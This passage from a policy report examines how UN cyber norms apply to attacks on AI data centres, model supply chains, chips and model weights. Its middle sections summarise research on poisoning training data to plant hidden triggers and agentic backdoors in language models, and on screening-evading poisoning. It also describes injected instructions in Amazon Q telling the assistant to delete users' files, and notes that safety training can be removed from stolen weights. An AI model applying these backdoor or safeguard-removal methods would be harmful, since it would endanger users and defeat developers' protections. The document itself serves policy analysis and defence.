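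In practice, governments have been less strict. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) described the prohibited conduct almost word for word but left out the phrase about international law. It said that Iran had disregarded norms and that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical infrastructure, but it did not name a binding rule. This avoided a legal argument but made the accusation easier for Iran's lawyers to dismiss.

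The UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force is the most serious rule that might apply. Lawyers generally ask whether a digital operation has effects comparable to a physical attack's. A cyberattack that started a fire and destroyed a data centre might qualify, while one that only wiped disks probably would not. Albania nonetheless called the operation against it "aggression" in a letter to the UN, and it considered asking its NATO allies for collective defence but decided against it.

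The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide for itself, such as whom to shelter. The messages on Albanian screens linked the attack to the MEK, which Albania shelters, so Albania can reasonably argue that the attack was coercive, although the messages expressed a grievance more than a demand. An attacker who silently disabled an AI company's data centre to slow down a competitor might not be trying to change any government decision, and the rule would then be a poor fit.

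Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, including the digital infrastructure there, could fill this gap. The 2021 experts agreed that sovereignty applies to states' digital activities but did not agree on what violates it. Governments disagree on whether it is a rule that a state can break or only a principle from which rules such as non-intervention follow. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three camps and notes that Britain and the United States hold different views within the third. The table applies those positions to data centres.

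| Position on sovereignty | Held by | Attack that wipes a data centre | Intrusion that has done no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation | France, African Union | Violation | Violation |
| A violation requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions | Japan, most Western states | Violation, because the site stops working | Usually no violation |
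| International law does not yet contain a separate rule of sovereignty | United Kingdom | Unlawful only under another rule, such as non-intervention | Unlawful only under another rule |
| No clear position | United States | Unclear | Unclear |

The second position follows the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to Kurosaki, each position reflects a trade-off. A broad rule of sovereignty protects a state's networks from foreign intruders, but it also limits what the state's own agencies may do in other countries' networks. Britain and the United States have large intelligence services that often operate in foreign networks, so they have had reason to avoid the rule.

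Kurosaki argues that AI is changing this calculation. Many governments now seek AI sovereignty, the capacity to develop and control AI systems without depending on foreigners. By January 2026 an index from the think tank CNAS listed nearly 130 AI sovereignty initiatives in more than 50 countries. Britain has described its AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets", and a US executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to prioritise defending AI systems as critical national infrastructure. Both governments want to protect these assets from intrusions, but their legal positions make it hard to call many intrusions unlawful.

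In practice, a victim state may take countermeasures only if the attack was a wrongful act. Otherwise, it can only impose sanctions, expel diplomats or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki expects such pressures to push customary law towards the view of France and the African Union. Customary law forms when states behave consistently because they believe the law requires it.

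The argument is more persuasive for secret theft and tampering than for shutdowns. A wiped data centre has clearly lost its functionality, so most Western states already have grounds to call the attack unlawful. But a shutdown that coerces nobody and falls short of force may break no rule that Britain recognises.

States' interests may also change well before the law does. The United States opposed a dedicated group on international law in the Global Mechanism, and Japan needs legal room for its own programme of entering and neutralising attackers' systems. China and Russia champion sovereignty, yet other states regularly accuse them of violating it. Kurosaki answers that a state that breaks a rule and denies doing so leaves the rule intact, because only openly claiming a right to act would weaken it. This is legally sound, but the rule's survival does little to help the owner of an attacked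 network.

### Power, cooling and network links

A cyberattack on the power grid could indirectly shut down a data centre. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), published by the European technology policy think tank Interface, lists an operation in which intruders remotely manipulated grid controls and cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. A data centre that lost grid power this way would switch to batteries and generators, and would fail only if the outage outlasted its fuel or the backup systems did not start.

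If it did fail, the victim could base its complaint on the damage to the grid. But attackers who wanted to black out a city could say they had not intended to stop the data centre. The loss of computing would then mainly be evidence of how much harm the blackout did.

Cooling controls are part of the data centre, so an attack on them is easier to interpret as an attack on the data centre itself. Servers normally shut themselves down before they overheat. An intruder who also disabled those safeguards might ruin the chips, which could take months to replace. Cyberattacks have caused physical damage before, including to a German steel mill's blast furnace and to centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Such damage would violate sovereignty even under the stricter *Tallinn Manual* test and would strengthen a claim that the attacker had used force.

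A cyberattack can also make a data centre unreachable without damaging it. In December 2023 the Russian-backed group Sandworm shut down Kyivstar, a Ukrainian telecommunications company. The outage was total and disabled early warning systems in some villages, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine Blackjack hackers take down Moscow ISP in revenge for Kyivstar attack*. In peacetime, norm (f) would protect a telecommunications company directly if its government had designated it as critical infrastructure. To apply the norm to a data centre that lost its links, the data centre's government would have to argue that cutting them "otherwise impairs" the use of the data centre, which would be a fair description.

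### Intrusions that wait

Sandworm had been inside Kyivstar's network since at least May 2023, about seven months before the shutdown. Such an intrusion lets a state cause an outage later, perhaps during a crisis. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that gained access to US energy, water and other systems but has not yet disrupted them.

Norm (f) does not clearly cover hidden access. It uses the present tense, referring to activity that "damages" or "impairs" infrastructure, and hidden access does neither while the service keeps running. The victim could argue that malware impairs a system by making it untrustworthy, but the norm refers to the "use and operation" of infrastructure, and customers would have noticed no difference. Under France's view of sovereignty, the intrusion is already unlawful, which meets one condition of norm (f) but not the requirement of damage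 or impairment.

Interface suggests that such preparations might amount to a threat of force. That argument is hard to apply to a secret intrusion, because a government making a threat wants the other side to know about it. It becomes more plausible once a government hints at what its hackers could switch off.

Intruders who mean to destroy a system can look just like spies. In Albania, the hackers spent most of their time reading email. If technicians had discovered them in the eighth month, when gigabytes of messages were leaving the server, they would have had good reason to suspect ordinary espionage, which most governments tolerate. The signs of something worse came in the last two or three months, and an intruder can switch from copying files to erasing them in minutes.

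Interface proposes looking at the target and the tools to judge whether an intruder intends espionage or disruption. A water company holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there is probably preparing to disrupt it. This reasoning is much more useful for a data centre's cooling and power controls, which hold little information a spy would want, than for its servers, which may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. Software that can wipe disks, activate on many machines at once or operate industrial equipment also suggests planned disruption, because it has little use in quiet espionage.

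### Red flags as a more precise test

Interface developed these ideas with a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers. The study criticises norm (f) as sound in theory but vague in practice. Germany, for instance, designates only some of its hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a state might impair a smaller one without breaching the norm, even if patients died. As a supplement it proposes seven red flags, any of which would mark an operation outside armed conflict as irresponsible:

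- physical harm, injury or death;
- widespread psychological harm;
- interference in domestic political processes;
- physical disruption or destruction;
- hidden access placed in civilian systems for later disruption;
- preparation of a future battlefield;
- lack or loss of control over the operation.

The flags would cover several cases that norm (f) misses. Hidden access to a data centre's cooling controls would raise the fifth flag, even if no one had used it. Malware that spread from its target to other companies' servers would raise the seventh flag, and good intentions would not excuse the attacker. The test does not depend on official designation, so an attack on a small data centre would count if it injured a hospital's patients.

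The list has a gap for data centres, though. Its fourth flag concerns physical effects, partly because operators can restore most software, whereas turbines and pipelines take longer to repair. But an attacker could permanently erase a cloud company's data without injuring anyone or breaking a machine. If the victims were mainly online shops, the operation might raise no flag, unless it alarmed the public enough to count as psychological harm. Drafters who borrow the list would do well to add the irreversible destruction of data on which the public depends.

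How states use the flags could also be somewhat dangerous. Interface argues that the flags should prompt a firm response, and that a victim might be justified in disabling an attacker's systems before the malware takes effect. Those systems may well be rented servers in another country's data centre, shared with customers who have nothing to do with the attack. A hasty response could shut down the kind of facility the rules are supposed to protect.

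### What each state should do after an attack

A government can use norms (c), (g) and (h) before anyone has established who was responsible for an attack. Under norm (g), Albania had the task of protecting its own network. The hackers had entered through a SharePoint flaw that a public catalogue had listed since 2019, and Albanian prosecutors later investigated several IT employees for possible misconduct. Poor security does not excuse the attacker, because norm (f) also protects those who do not keep their software up to date.

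The host state would have to work through the operator of a commercial data centre. G7 members say they require companies to improve their protection and report incidents. The 2021 guidance adds that each state should decide what measures it needs to restore services. For a data centre, these might include backups that an intruder in the management systems cannot reach.

Albania received the kind of help that other states are expected to give under norm (h). The United States worked there for weeks with private companies to investigate the attack and repair the damage, and Microsoft also assisted. To speed up requests for help, the UN General Assembly's guidance recommends common templates, with a reply that confirms receipt and states when and on what terms help could come. G7 countries have 24-hour contact points.

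The norm concerns requests from states, but after an attack on an AI data centre, the operator and the model's developer would know most about what went wrong. Their government would need their agreement to pass technical details to foreign experts, and a developer may hesitate to give outsiders access to its weights. The government and the companies would be sensible to agree on terms for sharing details and access before an emergency.

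Third states become involved because attackers rarely connect to their targets directly. In the Albanian case, the FBI traced IP addresses to Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the United States and Albania itself. The addresses belonged to commercial VPN services, which hide the origin of a customer's traffic by relaying it through other servers. Under norm (c), a government that received a notification might ask the hosting company to preserve its records and cut off the customer. One that lacks the technical skill could ask another state or a private company for help.

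A victim can base such a request on norm (c) or norm (h), but a careful request would cite both, because each may cover activity that the other does not. Norm (c) covers only internationally wrongful acts, and the British government could answer that a breach of sovereignty alone is not one. Norm (h) avoids this argument because it refers to "malicious" activity against critical infrastructure, whether or not the activity is unlawful. But norm (h) refers to activity "emanating from" a state's territory, while the guidance on norm (c) expressly includes activity "transiting through" it.

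Iran was in a different position because its accusers said it had carried out the attack itself. If that was true, norm (f) required it to stop. Denying the attack would not have released Iran from the other norms. If private hackers had attacked Albania from Iranian territory, Iran should still have investigated once notified and taken reasonable steps to end the activity. Kastelic found that Iran regards due diligence as a legal obligation, so it could hardly object to this in principle. A victim that cannot prove who gave the orders can therefore still ask for an investigation, and a refusal would be worth recording.

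The 2021 guidance encourages the two sides to consult. Albania instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September 2022 and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. Two days later, hackers attacked the police system that records who enters and leaves the country. The authorities had to suspend it, and queues formed at the border.

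## Poisoned training data, tampered models and hidden functions in chips

The hackers in Albania revealed their attack by encrypting files and wiping disks, but an attacker who corrupts an AI system wants it to keep running. For example, a hospital might use a model to sort incoming patients by urgency, unaware that someone has trained it to rank a patient as low priority whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes. The model would pass its tests and the servers would run normally. The hospital might not notice until several patients had been harmed, if it noticed at all.

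Norm (f) could apply to this attack in principle, because a model that misjudges patients impairs the hospital's service. But the service isn't impaired until the phrase appears, and an attack on the model's developer alone may not be covered if no government has designated the developer as critical infrastructure. Norms (i) and (j) require less of states, but they avoid both problems because they cover digital products of any kind and apply without proof of damage or of a breach of international law.

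### What norms (i) and (j) ask of states

Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains so that "end users can have confidence in the security of ICT products". They should also seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques and "the use of harmful hidden functions". A hidden function is something a product does without its user's knowledge. The 2021 United Nations guidance gives the example of backdoors, which are concealed ways to enter or control a system.

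Neither sentence explicitly bars states from planting hidden functions themselves, and "seek to prevent" reads like an instruction to a regulator. But a government that put backdoors into exported products could hardly claim to be seeking to prevent their use, so the norm implies restraint. The national bans that the guidance suggests would go a little further, but such laws may well exempt the state's own intelligence agencies.

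Most of the guidance on norm (i) concerns ordinary regulation. It suggests impartial certification of products, security requirements for vendors throughout a product's life, and common rules that work across borders. A UN text in the Cyber Policy Portal adds "objective cooperative measures". According to the UN transcript, Italy told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that its national cybersecurity agency implements the norm by certifying products and strengthening trusted procurement. Albania described a national certification scheme.

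Norm (j) deals with vulnerabilities, weaknesses in a product that an attacker could exploit. In responsible reporting, whoever finds a weakness tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and publishes the details afterwards. The 2021 guidance suggests that states protect researchers from prosecution and curb the commercial trade in vulnerabilities. The norm applies equally to accidental and planted flaws, so a researcher can report a suspicious one without establishing who put it there.

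### How little it takes to poison a model

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. Large models looked fairly safe on that measure, because even a tiny share of their data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs more text to poison a larger model.

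Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

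Almost any government or determined individual could publish 250 web pages. Getting a developer to collect them is harder, and a model that produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a serious threat. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later rounds of training that turn a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

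Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether behaviour planted through poisoned training data survives later training on clean data. They trained three models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing, survived. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a different kind of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

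The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so a buyer who relied on ordinary testing would have no warning. But the planted text in the main experiments made up one part in a thousand of the training set, or about 100 million tokens. That is more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents of Souly's 2025 study. At one part in 200,000, which is close to Souly's amount, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. Leading commercial models are far larger than any of the models tested, so the rise in vulnerability with size is a reason to worry about them but doesn't measure their risk.

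Screening data before training can miss poisoned data, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated. The researchers gave an existing model extra training on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the same model, which had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and after this training the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question contained a particular name, and never did so for other names.

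Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training doesn't determine which of them the odd behaviour is tied to. The clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. In a further experiment, clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under one particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. An inspector who tested a suspect dataset by itself could clear it in good faith and be wrong. An attacker who knew how a developer screened its data might also be able to write text that passed the screen.

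These results affect what anyone can expect of a state under norm (i), which calls only for "reasonable steps". In May 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to record where their data came from, control who can change it, and use digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that no longer match if someone alters the file.

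These measures work well against someone who tampers with a dataset after the developer has collected it. They help much less if a web page was poisoned before the developer copied it, because the fingerprint will match the poisoned text. A government that makes its developers follow the joint guidance has probably taken reasonable steps, but it can't promise other governments a clean model.

### Software, shared models and data under the two norms

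Software is the easiest case, as an incident in July 2025 shows. An intruder inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, through the public site where Amazon keeps the tool's source code. The instructions told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon included them in an official release, then noticed and withdrew that version. The company said that a coding error kept the instructions from running and that no customers were harmed.

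Norm (f) would barely apply to this incident even if a state had been behind it, because it damaged nothing. Norm (i) fits it well. The assistant is an ICT product, the intruder came in through its supply chain, and the instructions were a harmful hidden function whether or not they ran. Nobody has shown that a state was involved, but the norm's call for reasonable steps applies either way.

AI developers rely on many such products. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) lists attacks on the sites that distribute models, the machines used for training, and the software packages that other programs depend on. It argues that securing an individual model cannot deal with these threats. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Amazon case supports it because the weakness was in how Amazon released its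 software, not in the model.

At the Global Mechanism in July 2026, Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking it through commercial software, hardware and supply chains, and named products from Cisco and HP, according to the United Nations transcript. Iran gave no technical evidence in the statement and did not say whether the attackers had planted flaws or used ones the makers left by mistake. The difference matters because norm (i) itself refers to hidden functions. Only the 2021 guidance mentions exploiting vulnerabilities, in a list of measures that states "can consider".

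The table sets out how far each norm reaches the main targets.

| Target | Norm (i), supply chains and hidden functions | Norm (j), reporting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Covers it clearly | Works as intended, since the maker can issue a fix |
| Shared model file | Covers it, and a planted trigger is a hidden function | Reporting works, but users may need a new model |
| Training data | Covers it as an ingredient of a product; doubtful for loose web text | Often there is no single owner to notify |
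| Chip | Covers it clearly, but states dispute openly announced functions | Reporting works, but the maker may be unable to repair chips already sold |

Model files are harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can delete a bad line of code, but a planted behaviour is spread across a model's weights, so the developer may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, replacing it there protects every user. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have downloaded the old file and built their own versions on it. Publishing the input that triggers the behaviour would warn them, but would also show everyone else how to use it. A reporting scheme for models should probably notify the distribution sites and the largest users first, and withhold the trigger for longer than usual.

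Norm (j) does not define a vulnerability, so governments could apply it to models without new text. In July 2026 Access Now, a digital rights organisation, urged states to recognise that AI tools have "glaring security vulnerabilities" in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. This would be a useful first step, but a reporting scheme would need to concentrate on weaknesses that an outsider can exploit deliberately, because it would soon be overwhelmed if it accepted every strange answer from a chatbot. Researchers would also need protection, since searching for a hidden trigger can mean feeding a model thousands of odd inputs, which its terms of use may forbid. Italy called for clear legal safeguards for security researchers in general.

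Training data is the least certain case. A company that sells a dataset is a supplier in the ordinary sense, but the owner of a web page that a developer copied without asking is not, so a delegate could reasonably deny that the page is part of anyone's supply chain. The better reading is that the finished model is the product and its training data is an ingredient, so poisoning the data undermines the product's integrity. The sentence on training data in the states' 2025 report gives this reading some support.

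How the norm applies also depends on what the poisoning does. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article on AI and state hacking, distinguishes general poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output in specific cases. A targeted trigger is a hidden function on any natural reading. General poisoning adds no function, so a victim would have to rely on the norm's first sentence, which refers more vaguely to integrity.

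### Location checks and remote controls in exported chips

The dispute over chips is unusual because a government has openly proposed to require the added function by law. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved some there through other countries. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

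A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Several servers can show that a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, is still somewhere near Malaysia. Some proposals would also let the maker or the government slow down or disable a chip that is found in the wrong place.

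On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

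Whether such features are "harmful hidden functions" depends on how they are built and announced. A location check would be hidden if the maker added it secretly at a government's request, as the Chinese regulator seemed to fear, but not if a public law required it and the chip's manual described it. Harm is harder to judge, because a chip that reports only its country barely affects an honest buyer's computing, but a military or a secretive company might consider its location sensitive.

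A remote switch is more serious even when everyone knows about it. Anyone who stole its control keys might be able to shut down data centres in many countries at once. The second sentence of norm (i) would not cover an openly disclosed switch, but buyers could still argue that the switch undermines the confidence that the first sentence is meant to protect. Using it could also raise an issue under norm (f), because it would act on machines in another country, possibly ones that served a hospital. The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026, by contrast, applied to a company on American territory.

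China and the United States can both find support in the 2021 guidance. China can cite the passages on transparent and impartial supply-chain rules and on letting all states "compete and innovate on an equal footing". The United States can answer that the latter passage also mentions safeguarding national security. In July 2026 China asked the Global Mechanism to develop common supply-chain rules and opposed politically motivated "man-made fragmentation" of supply chains. It did not mention chips in that passage, but export controls are an obvious target.

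A workable compromise would allow location checks if the maker discloses them, an independent laboratory can examine them and they cannot change how the chip computes. The guidance already suggests independent certification. Remote switches would need separate and much stricter treatment. Washington might object that a feature open to inspection is easier to remove, and Beijing might object to accepting any tracking at all. The compromise would therefore settle the question of hidden functions but not the dispute over exports.

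### Which models a norm should protect

At the Global Mechanism's July session, Switzerland wanted states to apply the existing norms before writing new ones, but it listed data poisoning and the manipulation of AI systems among the risks to critical infrastructure that the forum should discuss. China asked for new norms on AI's effect on cybersecurity and on data security, and proposed some kind of barrier around the most advanced models to guard against security and geopolitical risks. Neither offered a text on tampering with models. Anyone who drafts one, whether as guidance on norm (i) or as a new norm, will have to decide which models it covers.

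The simplest norm would prohibit states from tampering with any AI model. A ban this broad suits the way poisoning works, since someone who plants text on the open web can't control which developers collect it. However, few governments with capable intelligence services would agree not to tamper with the models of terrorist groups or hostile armies. A broad ban might also affect conduct that many people would defend. Some artists alter their images so that models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. The norm would not bind these artists, but their governments might face demands to stop them.

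A narrower norm would protect only models used in essential services, much as norm (f) protects critical infrastructure. More governments could accept it, but it would miss attacks made before an essential service adopts the model. For example, an attacker may plant poisoned text in spring, a developer may train a model on it in summer, and a hospital may adopt that model the following year. To cover such attacks, the norm would have to protect models that a state could reasonably expect essential services to adopt, which would include most of the leading general-purpose ones.

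Drafters could instead limit the norm to tampering with effects across borders. This fits the UN's concern with international security and leaves purely domestic matters to domestic law. It also covers a case the other versions may miss, in which a government orders one of its own companies to build a hidden behaviour into a model that foreigners use. A ban on "tampering" might not apply, because nobody broke in and the developer consented, but the effect on a foreign hospital would be the same as if an intruder had planted the behaviour. The weakness of this test is that a planted behaviour may have no effect until someone triggers it, so the text should refer to intended effects as well as actual ones.

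The best option is probably to combine the last two. A draft might read: "States should not conduct or knowingly support the covert alteration of an AI model, or of the data, software or hardware used to build or run it, so as to give the model harmful behaviour concealed from its users, where the model is offered to the public or supports essential services in another State."

This text would cover the hospital's sorting model and the government that corrupts its own company's exports. It would also cover the Amazon attack if a state had carried it out, because Amazon offers the assistant to the public. It would not cover a rival army's private model, which makes the text weaker but easier to accept. It also would not cover the theft of weights, because theft doesn't change the model. The word "concealed" would allow location checks that buyers know about, though governments would argue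 over "harmful". The text drops norm (f)'s condition that the conduct must breach international law, and some governments would want it back.

### Where poisoning ends and persuasion begins

*AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that Russian actors "groomed" AI chatbots to repeat propaganda by circulating fabricated articles online. Such articles can affect a chatbot's answers if a developer includes them in the training data or if the chatbot finds them in a web search while answering a question. The search route leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a norm on training data would not cover it, although users would see the same false answer. The search route is easier to close than the training route because the developer can block the site without retraining the model.

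Governments have long tried to influence what foreigners read, and much of what they publish now ends up in training data whether they intend it or not. A ban on every attempt to shape what models learn would cover embassy websites and tourist brochures. Limiting the ban to false statements would be worse, because a government could declare a critical newspaper's archive to be poison and demand that developers delete it. Norm (e), on human rights online, exists partly to discourage such censorship.

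A better test is whether the text affects the model in a way that a person reading it would not recognise. Readers can see and dispute the claim in a propaganda article, but a document that trains a model to run a stranger's command when a trigger appears is not meant to persuade anyone. Under this test, a norm on poisoning would not cover most propaganda, which governments would have to address under the rule of non-intervention or through their own media policies.

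Articles written only for machines fall between appeals to readers and poisoning. If a campaign publishes huge numbers of pages that hardly anyone visits, they are hard to call an appeal to readers, even though each page looks like ordinary news. Drafters could treat a lack of human readers and a disguised author as signs of poisoning, but neither should be decisive. Otherwise, a small exile newspaper with few readers and good reason to hide its writers' names would be mistaken for a poisoning campaign.

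Investigators can't always tell whether a text is poisoned by reading it, since even plain lists of numbers can teach a model something a reader wouldn't see. They might instead train a small model with and without the suspect documents and compare the results. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this would be reliable only if the rest of the training data resembled what the developer had used. The developer would have to share that data, or run the comparison itself and ask other governments to trust the result.

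## Stolen model weights and the gap left for espionage

An intruder who can tamper with a model can usually copy it as well. Copying leaves the model unchanged and the service running, so neither norm (i), on the integrity of products, nor norm (f) applies. A state could therefore steal the weights, a developer's most valuable file, without clearly breaching any of the eleven norms.

### What a thief gains

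Stolen model weights are a finished product. A thief with suitable chips and software could be running the model within days, whereas a state that stole the plans of a jet engine would still need metallurgists, machine tools and years of testing to build one.

The thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo much of this training with fairly little further training. Other safeguards, such as filters that check questions and answers, run on the developer's servers and don't protect a stolen copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Closed models are also more capable on average than models with published weights.

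Stolen weights do not include the training data or methods, so the thief cannot easily build the next version, and the stolen model loses value as the developer releases better ones. Serving the model to millions of customers also takes many chips. A stolen model would be most useful for work that needs one capable model and moderate computing power, such as searching for flaws in other countries' software.

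According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. An owner can easily miss a theft, so some may have gone undetected. The closest known case involved an insider. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and a jury has since convicted him. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a model's weights.

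### The legal position of espionage

The eleven norms do not prohibit espionage, probably because governments that can spy on one another generally do and want to continue. Some norms do cover parts of a spying operation. If spies planted a backdoor in a software library to reach a developer's servers, norm (i) would apply to the backdoor. If they also took users' conversations, the victim could cite norm (e), on privacy. Copying the weights would not breach either norm.

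International law is not much stricter. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the *Tallinn Manual*'s view that such spying "does not per se violate international law", although the method might. The legality of a theft would therefore depend on how the thief got in. Most Western states would say that an intruder who crashed the servers while copying the weights had violated sovereignty. If the intruder copied them without disrupting anything, France would still consider it a violation, but Britain would not.

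The victim gains little by showing that the secrets were commercial. An older version of the CCDCOE entry reports that several legal scholars, including the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts, think general international law does not distinguish economic espionage from any other kind. States disagree on whether the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects trade secrets against a foreign government. It is also unclear whether the company could sue the spying state in a domestic court or under an investment treaty.

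Domestic criminal law is clearer, and many countries punish the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors can use these laws against an employee who lives in the same country as the developer, as the Google case shows, but they can rarely prosecute a foreign intelligence officer who remains abroad.

### The pledge of 2015

The United States and China once agreed to limit one kind of espionage. *The International Legal Regulation of Cyber Espionage* recounts that in February 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed a Chinese military unit for a huge spying campaign. The United States charged five Chinese officers the following year, and by the summer of 2015 it was considering sanctions. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent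 of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge covered only theft meant to benefit companies, so it did not restrict political and military spying. For example, US officials blamed China that year for copying the personal records of about 21.5 million people from a federal personnel agency. The pledge would not have covered this, because the records were useful to spies rather than to companies. The narrow wording made agreement possible. Washington maintained that it did not steal secrets for American firms, so it was giving up nothing, and Beijing denied stealing them for Chinese firms.

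In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, repeated the commitment in nearly the same words but left out "knowingly". Their version is politically binding on all G20 members, a wider group than the original covered, and one that includes most of the countries with large AI industries.

Studies of the pledge's effect are hard to interpret. The security company FireEye reviewed 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found that intrusions fell steeply between 2013 and 2016, but that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American indictments might also have contributed. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the first few weeks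 after the pledge, starting the next day. Both companies could count only the intrusions they detected, so some of the decline may be because hackers became more careful.

Many observers think the pledge had lapsed by 2018. That December, the United States charged two men whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with breaking into companies through their IT suppliers, and accused China of violating the pledge. China denied it. *Case Study 4* (2021), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds that the tariff war between the two countries had reduced China's incentive to follow the norm and turned violations into a bilateral matter. Neither government has formally withdrawn from the pledge, and the G20 text still stands.

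The pledge shows that rivals can agree on wording that separates one kind of spying from another. The evidence that it changed their behaviour is much weaker, and any restraint it produced depended on their wider relationship.

### Trade secret, military asset or both

The World Trade Organization's treaty protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model easily meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on the developer's security, which varies across the industry. Published weights don't qualify because they aren't secret.

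Weights can also be a military asset. A model that drafts contracts for a law firm can also sort intercepted messages or look for a way into an enemy's network, often without modification. The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 reflected this concern. The most capable closed models are therefore both trade secrets and military assets, and a government that steals one can use it for both commercial and military purposes.

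This is a problem for any rule modelled on the 2015 pledge. A state caught stealing a model could say that its intelligence service wanted the model for its own work, and the service could pass the file to a company a year later. The victim would have to prove what the thief intended at the time, which is much harder than proving the theft itself.

Drafters could partly address the problem by presuming a commercial purpose whenever a company in the accused state offers a product built on the stolen weights. To establish that link, investigators might compare the two models' errors and unusual phrasing, or the weights themselves if the company had published them. The presumption would not cover a model used only by an army, which the pledge did not cover either.

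### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that do this to a competitor's model without permission. The distiller gets a large number of answers but never the weights, and usually produces an imitation that is weaker in some respects.

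In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns against its model, Claude. It said they had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
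| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, the use of tools and computers, and the analysis of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the total, and MiniMax for roughly four fifths. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and the data attached to requests, and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

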